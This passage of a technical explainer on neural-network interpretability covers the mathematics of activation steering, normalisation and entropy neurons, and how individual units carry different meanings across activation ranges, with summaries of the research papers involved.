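Training easily gets close to perfect in this setting. In one trial, gradient descent reached a loss of about 1.3318, close to the minimum of about 1.3317. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the description of language is much less realistic, since real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely matches a fixed list of tokens.

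To build the steering direction, they average the vectors of some contexts from the target concept and subtract the average vector of an equal number of other contexts. They define a token's log-odds, M, as its average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average after the others. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(α·M) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same calculation as in the pond example, with α in place of h and M in place of the weights.

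Their Theorem 3.3 follows from the same derivative. As α increases, tokens with the highest log-odds always gain probability and tokens with the lowest always lose it. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller values of α than tokens inside it. The location of each peak also depends on the context, so a value of α that suits one prompt may be too large for another.

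Theorem 3.6 concerns the total probability P of all the tokens in a concept:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−r − ν))

Here r is the logarithm of P/(1 − P) before steering, and ν is the integral, from 0 to α, of the gap between the average log-odds inside the concept and outside it. For the target concept this gap is always positive, so P rises with α. The curve is only roughly a sigmoid because the gap changes with α. If "pond" and "lake" formed one concept in the earlier table, their total probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.50, 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00, even though the probability of "pond" alone rises and then falls. After a target token peaks, the probability it loses goes to other target tokens with higher log-odds.

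If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, its probability approaches zero under strong steering in either direction. The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula and its proof give zero. If all of a concept's tokens have log-odds no higher than those of any other token, its probability falls throughout.

An earlier analysis by Park and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two papers use different model assumptions and measure concepts differently. Sampled text may also not reveal a change in the probability of a very unlikely token, because such tokens hardly ever appear in it.

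Steering also raises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For small α, the increase is α² times half the variance of the log-odds, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so any small step in either direction makes predictions worse.

### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

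The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 texts that expressed it. The 500 contrasting texts came either from the model under test, starting from an empty prompt, or from Gemma writing about the opposite concept. The steering direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at one layer, and the researchers usually added it at every position in the prompt.

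They then plotted the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most rose to a peak and fell, while a few kept rising and came to dominate. The pattern held across models and concepts, and also when they used only ten texts of each kind or steered only the last position in the prompt. This is good evidence that the humps occur in ordinary language models. But because they chose the tokens by their rank under very strong steering, we can't tell from the plots how much of the whole vocabulary behaves this way.

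The tokens that came to dominate generally had extreme log-odds at the final layer, as the theory requires, but generally not at intermediate layers. The simplified model has no layers between the steered vector and the logits, so it should fit best at the final layer. Steering an early layer still produced humps, but the tokens were less related to the concept.

To estimate the probability of a whole concept, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each one expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with several exceptions:

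- Early layers gave erratic curves.
- Lying gave less clean curves than joy.
- Llama 2 behaved less consistently than the other models.
- At some strengths, punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated.

A bend in a curve can come from the measurement rather than the model. In one exception, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the measured presence of the concept rise, dip and rise again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared when the judge was given stricter instructions and examples of near misses.

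Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models, as predicted. At large strengths it levelled off because of a component that the simplified model leaves out.

### Normalisation makes units compete

A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Before a layer uses the vector, a normalisation step usually rescales it. RMSNorm divides each number in the vector by the root mean square of all the numbers, which is the square root of the average of their squares. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean. Both usually then multiply each result by a learned weight. The next example sets these weights to 1.

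Take a vector of just two numbers, h and 1, and let the logit be the sum of the two after RMSNorm:

| h | Root mean square | h after scaling | 1 after scaling | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| towards infinity | towards infinity | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The logit rises until h = 1 and then falls back towards its starting value, although both weights are positive. Non-negative weights no longer guarantee that the logit never falls as h rises, because raising h also raises the number by which the other activations are divided.

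The two effects separate neatly. Let r be the root mean square of n numbers, w the weight of h after scaling, and s = h²/(n·r²) the share of h in the total of all the squares. Then:

h · dz/dh = w·h/r − s·z

The left side is the rate at which the logit z changes for a proportional increase in h. On the right, w·h/r is the part of the logit that comes directly from h, and s·z is the reduction that occurs because increasing h also increases the divisor r. At h = 3, the direct part is 1.34, the share s is 0.9 and the logit is 1.79, so the rate is 1.34 − 0.9 × 1.79 = −0.27 and the logit falls as h increases. In a vector of thousands of numbers, a typical share is tiny, so the reduction matters most for units with very large outputs.

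The normalisation before the output also means that a unit in the last hidden layer no longer has a constant effect on each logit. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, ignores this by treating the scale as fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with removing a component's output and recomputing the scale. For GPT-2 Small's attention heads, which move information between tokens, the shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

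They also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by replacing its changing scale with a fixed one, a layer at a time, and training the model briefly after each replacement. The loss rose only slightly. The error of direct logit attribution dropped to zero, because without a changing scale attribution is the same calculation as removing the component. But a gradient-based estimate of changes to the residual stream before each layer did not become more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause most of that error. After training, batch normalisation causes no such competition because it uses fixed averages and amounts to a linear map.

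Normalisation explains why the harm from steering levels off. In the two-number example, as h grows much larger than the other number, the scaled vector approaches (1.41, 0), whatever the other number was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the equivalent for a whole transformer (Proposition 4.1), showing that as α grows, the steered logits approach those the model would produce from the normalised steering direction alone. Later layers cannot prevent this, because each receives a normalised vector and can add only a limited amount, while α times the steering direction grows without limit.

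Very strong steering therefore makes the prediction independent of the prompt. In the simplified model, the logits keep growing until the tokens with the highest log-odds have all the probability. In a transformer, the logits settle at finite values, so other tokens can still have some probability. Every response curve along the steering direction flattens at both ends, and any changes of direction occur in between.

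### Entropy neurons

A unit can change probabilities through the normalisation scale even if its weight to every logit is zero. Suppose the final vector is (3, 1, n). After RMSNorm, the first two numbers are the logits for two labels, and no logit uses n. If n = 0, the root mean square is 1.83, the logits differ by 1.10 and the leading label has a probability of 75%. Raising n increases the root mean square, which shrinks the difference between the logits. The leading label's probability falls to 64% at n = 5 and 58% at n = 10.

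The probabilities depend on the square of n, so the unit's effect depends on what other units contribute to n. If they contribute −5 and the unit contributes h, the leading label has a probability of 64% at h = 0, 75% at h = 5 and 64% again at h = 10. The probability rises as the unit cancels the other units' contribution and falls once h exceeds 5, even though the unit has no weight to the logits.

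With more than two labels, the softmax can itself make a label's probability rise and then fall as the scale increases. Increasing the scale shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which raises a label's probability when its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. The label with the highest logit therefore always loses probability and the one with the lowest always gains it, so only labels in between can gain at first and lose later.

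Researchers have found units of this kind in language models and call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of a prediction, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its output weights were among the largest in the model, but its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other unit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and training penalises large weights, so the unit presumably had some other use.

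When the researchers fixed the entropy neuron's activation at higher values, the LayerNorm scale and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. Another unit wrote in almost the opposite direction and lowered both. In some cases, though, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The researchers did not explain this, but the (3, 1, n) example would produce the same effect if other units had already pushed n the other way.

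In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a unit affects the loss through the LayerNorm scale. They replaced the unit's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss twice, once letting the scale respond and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen units in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the two results barely differed. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was fixed.

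GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in that vector's space have almost no influence on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, which correspond to n. They also found similar units in other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

One of these units seems to act as a hedge. It slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the model's predictions become very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the unit from rising above its earlier average during a repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. A high activation of this unit is therefore a sign that the model will spread its probability more widely, rather than favour a particular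 token.

Experiments by Baroni and colleagues give the most direct confirmation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of three entropy neurons with its average changed the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, this effect disappeared. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. But removing LayerNorm may not account for the whole difference, because the same units also had less effect in a control model that kept LayerNorm and received the same amount of extra training.

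Entropy neurons can occasionally change which token is most probable. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Among answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the statement, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random sets of units. Among answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

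Dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change their order, so the switches must come from the units' small direct effects on the logits, or from constants that some models add after normalising. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively small weights, so large weights, as seen in GPT-2, are not a reliable way to recognise them. These units also do not account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's entropy neurons stay largely the same after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, although its confidence changes.

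### Large activations that mostly rescale

The softmax inside attention heads allows similar control. An attention head gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to one and outputs a weighted average of what it reads from them. In GPT-2 Medium, the beginning-of-text token typically contributes very little to this average, so giving it more weight shrinks the head's whole output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* identifies a unit in layer 4 that has this effect on a head in layer 5. Removing the unit's positive activation reduced the attention to the beginning-of-text token and made the head's output larger. Raising such a unit's activation therefore weakens the head's output, whichever labels that output would have supported.

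Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found the counterpart for RMSNorm in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In each model, a few fixed positions in the residual stream have much larger activations than the rest for almost every token. Because these activations are large regardless of the input, they can hardly indicate a particular feature of it. In a model Qiu and colleagues trained, the learned weight that RMSNorm applied to such a position after the division fell as low as 0.004, while most other weights stayed near 1. The position therefore increases the divisor for all the others but contributes almost nothing itself.

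Capping these large values at 100 made training fail in a 2-billion-parameter model, and capping them at 1,000 left the loss slightly higher. But the model needed the large values only for rescaling. In a version that already had a gate in its attention layers, adding a small gate after each normalisation let the network rescale its activations directly. The largest activation dropped from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly.

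## When different activation ranges go with different labels

People who observe a network's activations without changing them usually want to know which label a given activation makes more likely. A moderate activation can be evidence for a label and a high one evidence against it, even if increasing the unit's activation raises the label's logit linearly.

### The evidence in a single activation

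For an activation h, the log-likelihood ratio introduced earlier is

LLR(h) = ln [ p(h, given the label) / p(h, given no label) ]

For a continuous activation, p is a probability density. A positive log ratio favours the label, and a negative one counts against it. Adding the log ratio to the label's log odds before seeing the activation gives its log odds afterwards.

Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 when the label holds, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 otherwise. Subtracting the logarithms of the two densities gives

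LLR(h) = 0.693 − 2(h − 1)² + h²/2

The constant is ln 2 because the label's distribution is half as wide as the other and therefore twice as tall. The next term lowers the ratio as h moves away from 1, the centre of the label's activations. The last term raises the ratio as h moves away from 0, the centre of the other activations. The right-hand column below assumes that the label applies to 10% of inputs.

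| h | Log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6.81 | 0.001 | 0.01% |
| 0 | −1.31 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 4/3 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 3 | −2.81 | 0.06 | 0.7% |

The ratio peaks at h = 4/3 and favours the label only between about 0.38 and 2.29. That range contains 89% of the inputs with the label and 34% of the others. Above 2.29, the unit is at its most active, but only about 5% of the inputs there have the label, half the usual frequency, because that range contains 0.5% of the inputs with the label and 1.1% of the others. Anyone who named the unit after its top-activating examples would probably miss the label.

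The bend comes from the difference in spread. If both standard deviations were 1, the squared terms would cancel and leave a straight line, LLR(h) = h − ½. Normal distributions with unequal spreads always produce a bend, but it may lie at activations that almost no input reaches. For example, if the label's standard deviation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the peak would move to h = 5.3. If the label has the wider distribution, the curve is a valley, and both very low and very high activations favour the label.

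None of this requires a reversal in the later layers. If the unit is in the last hidden layer with a weight of 1, raising h from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the logit, although the label is even less likely at an activation of 4 than at 3. The network can then predict well only if other units lower the logit on such inputs, as b does in the earlier formula a − b. If the unit is in an earlier layer, the later layers can instead make the logit rise and then fall as h increases, as the pair of ReLUs did. Training may produce this reversal because it can improve predictions.

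### Mixed contents and intermediate values

A polysemantic unit can produce a hump even when all the spreads are equal. Suppose a unit's activation h averages 0 on empty backgrounds, 1.5 on cars and 3 on cats, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio for "car" against "background" is 6h − 4.5, which rises with h. Against "cat" it is 13.5 − 6h, which falls as h increases. Against an equal mixture of backgrounds and cats, it is −3.8 at h = 0, 4.5 at h = 1.5 and −3.8 again at h = 3.

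"Car" is the middle label here, as "pond" was between "puddle" and "lake". If the three labels are equally common, a softmax over the logits 0, 6h − 4.5 and 12h − 18 gives exactly the right probabilities. A last-layer unit can therefore make full use of such bands even though its effect on each logit is linear. If the spreads are unequal, the unit can't do this alone, because the log-ratio of two labels' probabilities then contains an h² term.

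The same three distributions could describe a unit whose activation grows with the size of a fruit, with cherries at 0, apples at 1.5 and melons at 3. People wouldn't call that unit polysemantic, even though the evidence for "apple" depends on activation in the same way as the evidence for "car". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction depends on human vocabulary, because a unit looks polysemantic when people have no single concept for the set of inputs that activate it.

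Zhang and colleagues also prove when a single ReLU unit can be active on every example of a concept and inactive on everything else. The convex hull of the concept's examples must not touch the convex hull of all the other examples. A convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them. Apples don't meet the condition on the size axis because the line from cherries to melons runs through them. Two units can isolate apples if one is active above 0.75 and the other below 2.25, because both are active only between those values. With several units, the concept's hull only has to exclude the other examples.

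These proofs concern sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, few of them active at once. They establish which units could exist, but not which ones training finds. They also treat a unit as either on or off, whereas someone who reads a single unit by activation range can pick out the apples without a second unit.

### Value units and their bands

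In the 1990s, Michael Dawson and others built networks with "value units," which are designed to respond most to intermediate values. Each unit has a Gaussian activation function, so its activation is highest when its pre-activation equals a particular value and falls off on both sides. A single value unit can compute exclusive-or by adding two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and responding most to a sum of 1.

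Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network of value units on logic problems and found marked bands in its hidden units' activations. They report in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* that they could interpret almost all of the bands. In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, Berkeley describes the method. The network had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs, and it classified 576 short arguments by type and validity. After training, the researchers ran all the arguments through it again and plotted each hidden unit's activations as dots along a scale. They identified bands in the plots and looked for what the arguments in each band had in common, such as an input that always had the same value or two inputs that always matched.

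Hidden unit 8 had three clean bands:

| Mean activation | Arguments in the band | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 192 | or |
| 0.11 | 192 | if … then |
| 0.82 | 192 | not both … and |

Every training example with an activation near 0.11 contains "if … then", and none in the other two bands does. Berkeley says that this unit was not typical. Unit 3, for example, had activations near zero for 456 arguments with nothing definite in common. The 12 arguments with activations near 0.81 shared a long list of properties, including the connective "or", while the 86 with activations near 0.99 shared only two relations between letters. Unit 3's highest band had a broader meaning than the one below it.

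These bands are probably sharp largely because of the task. All the inputs were on-off signals, and two of them encoded the connective. A unit that depends on only two such signals has at most four possible activations, whatever its activation function. Clean bands are less likely when the inputs vary continuously, as they do in images.

Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, describe a network that used six hidden units to answer 312 questions about six family trees, such as who James's father is. One unit had six bands of 52 questions, one for each family. A band in another unit contained exactly the 156 questions about male relatives. But many bands grouped people in ways that have no everyday name, and the network identified a person by combining the bands of four units. Piercey and Dawson conclude that a band in a value unit network usually has a meaning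 only in combination with others. The activation of one unit is therefore weak evidence for a label such as "Andrew", though the combination determines the answer.

### A separate label for each range

The Network Dissection method examines only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the approach to the rest of the range. They worked mainly with the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, and a set of images in which people had marked concepts.

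For each unit, K-means clustering divided the non-zero activations into five ranges. A search then looked for the label that best matched the image regions where the activation fell within each range. A label could combine up to three concepts using "and", "or" and "and not". One unit's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. Another unit's labels all concerned streets, in increasingly specific settings.

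La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the whole activation range. Mu and Andreas had earlier found 31% in the top range alone. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. Their standard was also stricter, because they counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all five ranges were related. If a unit had an independent 31% chance of failing this test in each range, 84% of units would be counted as polysemantic. The figures therefore suggest that looking only at the top range misses most of the polysemanticity, but they don't show that lower ranges are any more mixed than the top one.

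The method could be creating the ranges it reports. K-means returns five clusters when set to find five, even if the activations form one smooth hump, and the search returns a best label for each cluster, however poor the match. La Rosa and colleagues tested part of this objection by running the method on untrained networks. All the clusters received vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", which they call default labels. In the trained ResNet18, 93% of the lowest clusters and 37% of the next lowest had default labels, but at most 1% of the upper three did. In a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the default labels were concentrated in the middle cluster, around zero. Labels further from zero therefore seem to reflect something the network has learned.

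The boundaries between ranges are less certain. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend heavily on the ranges the clustering finds, and suspect that the clustering also produces some labels that mix default and specific concepts. With more than five clusters, many labels repeated across clusters and fewer than about 30% were new, so the extra boundaries mostly split ranges that belonged together. The labels also match the activations only loosely. In the highest range, the regions matching a label covered on average only 22% of the area where the unit was active in that range.

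Some differences between ranges may arise simply because a unit's activation rises as the network's view centres on one object. In ReLU layers, lower activations tended to go with general surroundings such as buildings or sky, and higher ones with particular objects. In the images, low activations often formed a ring around the object that the high activations marked. A unit like this has several range labels, but its behaviour would fit the traditional reading of activation as evidence quite well.

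La Rosa and colleagues also masked one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed 11.6% to 13.8%. The network evidently uses moderate activations about as much as high ones, but the count doesn't show whether moderate and high activations favor different labels.

### Switching off part of a unit's range

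In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) avoided clustering by using texts with known labels, such as news articles about sport or business. They recorded the activations of individual units (single positions in the residual stream) in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B separately for each label.

A unit's activations for a single label were close to normally distributed. In Llama, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal curve for 91% of units on one dataset and more than 99% on the other four. Extreme values were somewhat more common than in a normal distribution. A unit's average activation often differed between labels, most clearly in later layers. For one Llama unit, texts with activations near the science and technology average were about microchips. Texts near the upper end of that label's range mentioned subscription plans and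 a stock exchange, and some near the lower end were about elections or marathon running.

Haider and colleagues define a label's range in a unit as the unit's average activation on inputs with that label, plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 99% of a normal distribution. In the worked example above, the range would run from −0.25 to 2.25. It would include 59% of the inputs without the label, as well as activations below 0.38, which count against the label. This is because the range is calculated only from inputs with the label, without comparing them with other inputs.

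To remove a label from a model, they selected the half of GPT-2's units, or the 30% of Llama's, with the largest average absolute activations for that label. They then set each selected unit to zero, either on every input or only when its activation fell within the label's range. The table gives the resulting drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Target label, whole unit | Target label, range only | Other labels, whole unit | Other labels, range only |
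|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The losses on the target label are almost equal by design, because the label's range contains nearly all of its activations, so the side effects on other labels are a better comparison. Limiting the intervention to a range removed more than half of the side effects in GPT-2, but in Llama the other labels still lost between 48 and 66 points. BERT's accuracy on the other labels did not fall with either method. The range method did worse than zeroing whole units in one case, GPT-2 on news, where it reduced the model's confidence in the other labels by 22 points, compared with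 16.

Overlap between the labels' distributions explains much of the remaining damage. The measured overlap varies widely, although the abstract describes it as minimal. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, the overlap was below 25% in 86% of the comparisons between two labels. For Llama on emotions, it was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. The range method reduced Llama's side effects least on emotions. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot fully separate the concepts in a unit.

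The range method also disturbed ordinary text less. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the range method and to about 12 with whole units set to zero. Any intervention that acts less often would have some of this advantage. Varying the width of the ranges in GPT-2 on the news task gives better evidence that they matter. Widening the range reduced performance on the target label up to about 2.4 standard deviations and had little further effect on it after that, while performance on the other labels fell noticeably only beyond 2.7.

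A gentler version works even better. It sets an activation at the centre of the range to zero and shrinks activations less the closer they are to the edges, where they are halved. With this version, perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6, and accuracy on the other labels usually fell by less than 30 points.

The way Haider and colleagues choose units weakens one of their supporting arguments. They call a unit polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one label, and in GPT-2 more than 60% of the most active units were the same for positive and negative film reviews. But a unit with a large activation on every input would also qualify, like the fixed positions that Qiu and colleagues found in the residual stream. The separate distributions are better evidence, though the degree of separation varies from unit to unit. Of two GPT-2 units that ranked highly for every news category,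 one had partly separate bands and the other had bands that overlapped completely.

Haider and colleagues also applied the range method to sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, and it reduced side effects there too, even though those networks are meant to give each unit a single meaning. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that the size of a sparse autoencoder unit's activation is still not well understood. By default, the paper's method records only whether the unit is active.

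### Number units that a linear search misses

The method used to choose units can also hide bands that exist. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) demonstrate this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the hidden units' activations at the number. Some units' activations rose steadily with n. Others followed a bell-shaped curve, including those of a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that peaked near n = 18.

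When Wu and colleagues ranked units by their linear correlation with the number, none of the top units in any model had a bell-shaped activation pattern. They point out that this result follows from the method. A unit whose activations for the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 has zero correlation with the number, although the number fully determines its activation.

They then ranked the units by how well a quadratic curve predicted activations for numbers held out of the fit. A unit counted as bell-shaped if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. Of the top 30 units, 43% were bell-shaped in Llama 3.1 70B and 40% in Mistral Small 24B, but none were in Gemma 2 27B or in any Qwen model with 4 billion parameters or more. But every model had hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped units among all its well-tuned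 units, not just the top 30. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The method is also biased toward broad humps, because a quadratic curve fits narrow peaks badly.

These units might only respond to particular digits. To check, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the numbers written as words and correlated each unit's two curves. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70 for units with bell-shaped curves, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. In the Qwen models, the average for units with bell-shaped curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. The bell shapes therefore seem to partly reflect the size of the number, at least outside Qwen.

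A bell-shaped curve of this kind plots a unit's activation against the number, so it does not by itself mean that the evidence for a number peaks at an intermediate activation. If a unit's activation peaks at 18, higher activation is steadily better evidence for 18. If the activation instead rises all the way from 1 to 40, the evidence for 18 is strongest at an intermediate activation and weaker on both sides. The same is true of a bell-shaped unit for numbers away from its peak. In the unit that peaks at 18, for example, an activation at half strength might mean 10 or 26.

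Wu and colleagues also work out the best way to represent numbers with a single noisy value when training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur. The value should rise steadily as the number increases, with more of its range devoted to common numbers. If a number's frequency is proportional to 1/n, the scale is logarithmic, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2. Every number on this scale except the smallest and largest has an intermediate value. The models' individual units only partly follow this prediction, since many have bell-shaped responses.

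### Curved representations

Intermediate values also matter when a model represents a quantity along a curve that runs through several units. Suppose a layer places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with one unit giving the horizontal position and another the vertical position:

| Day | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
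| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

With a little noise in these values, the horizontal unit's evidence for "Tuesday" is strongest near 0.62 and weakens on both sides. Even near 0.62, distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday requires the vertical unit too. A weighted combination of the two units gives the direction of Tuesday on the circle. Its value is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for all the other days, so a higher value is always better evidence for Tuesday. Whether the evidence is humped or monotonic therefore depends on which combination of units someone reads.

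Character counts provide a real example. To break lines at a fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, a task that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) analyse in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares one model's layer-5 activations with a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. As the count increases, the value measured along the helix's axis rises steadily, but the value measured along a direction across the helix rises and falls repeatedly, so the same value can correspond to several counts.

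The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts between 20 and 150, but only 18% for counts between 20 and 300, so it describes only part of the model's range. The researchers also trained versions of the model to arrange the counts in a given shape, then measured how far each version's line breaks were from the correct position. The average error was 7.3 characters with the helix and 8.4 with an evenly spaced straight line. Training directly on line breaking reduced the error to 4.6 characters and left the fit to the helix almost unchanged, at 73% for the shorter range.

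## How monotonic trained networks turn out to be

Two ReLU units are enough to reverse a hidden unit's effect, but a trained network may contain few such reversals, or only weak ones. Researchers have rarely measured response curves for typical units. More often, they have studied how training pushes a unit, which units in a layer are on, or what happens along directions chosen because they work. Much of this evidence shows regular behaviour, though often over a limited range or in few contexts.

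### The push that training gives a unit

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer asked whether training pushes a unit's activation consistently up or down. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST. Every ten batches, they recorded the rate at which the loss changed with a unit's activation for each of 30,000 images, giving 2,350 recordings per image. A negative rate means a higher activation would have improved the prediction. They averaged the signs of these rates for each image, ignoring rates of zero, which appeared once the network was correct and very confident.

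For most images the sign averaged 1 or −1 over training, so it never changed. Each unit had a group of images for which a higher activation always helped and a group of about equal size for which it always hurt. The pre-activations of the two groups moved apart during training but never separated completely. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer conclude that hidden units behave like binary classifiers. Their histograms cover six randomly chosen units, one from each hidden layer of three networks: one with ReLU, one with sigmoid and one with no activation function.

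This experiment follows each image through training, while a response curve keeps the trained weights fixed and varies the activation. The activations changed during training, so units with sharply humped curves would probably have shown some sign changes. But the weights above those units also changed, so the experiment is weak evidence about the curves.

The loss depends on which label is correct, so the even split between images is not evidence of a context-dependent sign either. In the cat and dog network, the rate for unit A changed sign with the correct label, although the input and the weights stayed the same. A unit that always supports "3" against "7" has a negative rate on pictures of 3s and a positive one on pictures of 7s. The histograms for the network without activation functions had the same two peaks, even though each unit's effect on each logit is the same for all images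 in that network, apart from the effects of dropout.

### Images of one class switch on the same units

In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence that a unit's effect is stable, at least within a class. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on FMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. For each layer, they calculated the effective number of different on-off patterns among the test images of one class. In the first two layers, this number was close to 1,000, the number of test images per class, so nearly every image had its own pattern. In the later layers of networks that were deep and wide enough, it was close to 1, so each unit was on for virtually all the images of a class or for none of them.

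If two images switch on the same units in every layer above a given unit, the same paths lead from that unit to the output. By the path sum, a small increase in its activation then changes each logit at the same rate for both images. In these later layers, a unit's effect should therefore rarely depend on which image of a class the network receives. The effect can still differ between classes, and a large change in the activation can switch on other units above the unit.

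Davel and colleagues also tested how much the strength of a unit's activation helps classification beyond whether the unit is on. From the training images, they estimated how often each class produced a given state in each unit. They then classified test images by combining the estimates from all the units in a layer. One version of this classifier used only whether each unit was on or off, and another used the exact pre-activations. In the later layers, the two versions were about as accurate as each other and as the network itself.

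An active unit in such a layer is therefore good evidence for the group of classes that activate it, but higher activation seems to add little. This result applies to a whole layer, usually of 100 units, so the strength of a single unit's activation could still be informative when the others are unknown. The tasks were also easy, and adding noise to training, for example through batch normalisation, generally increased the number of patterns.

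### Single units with a steady role

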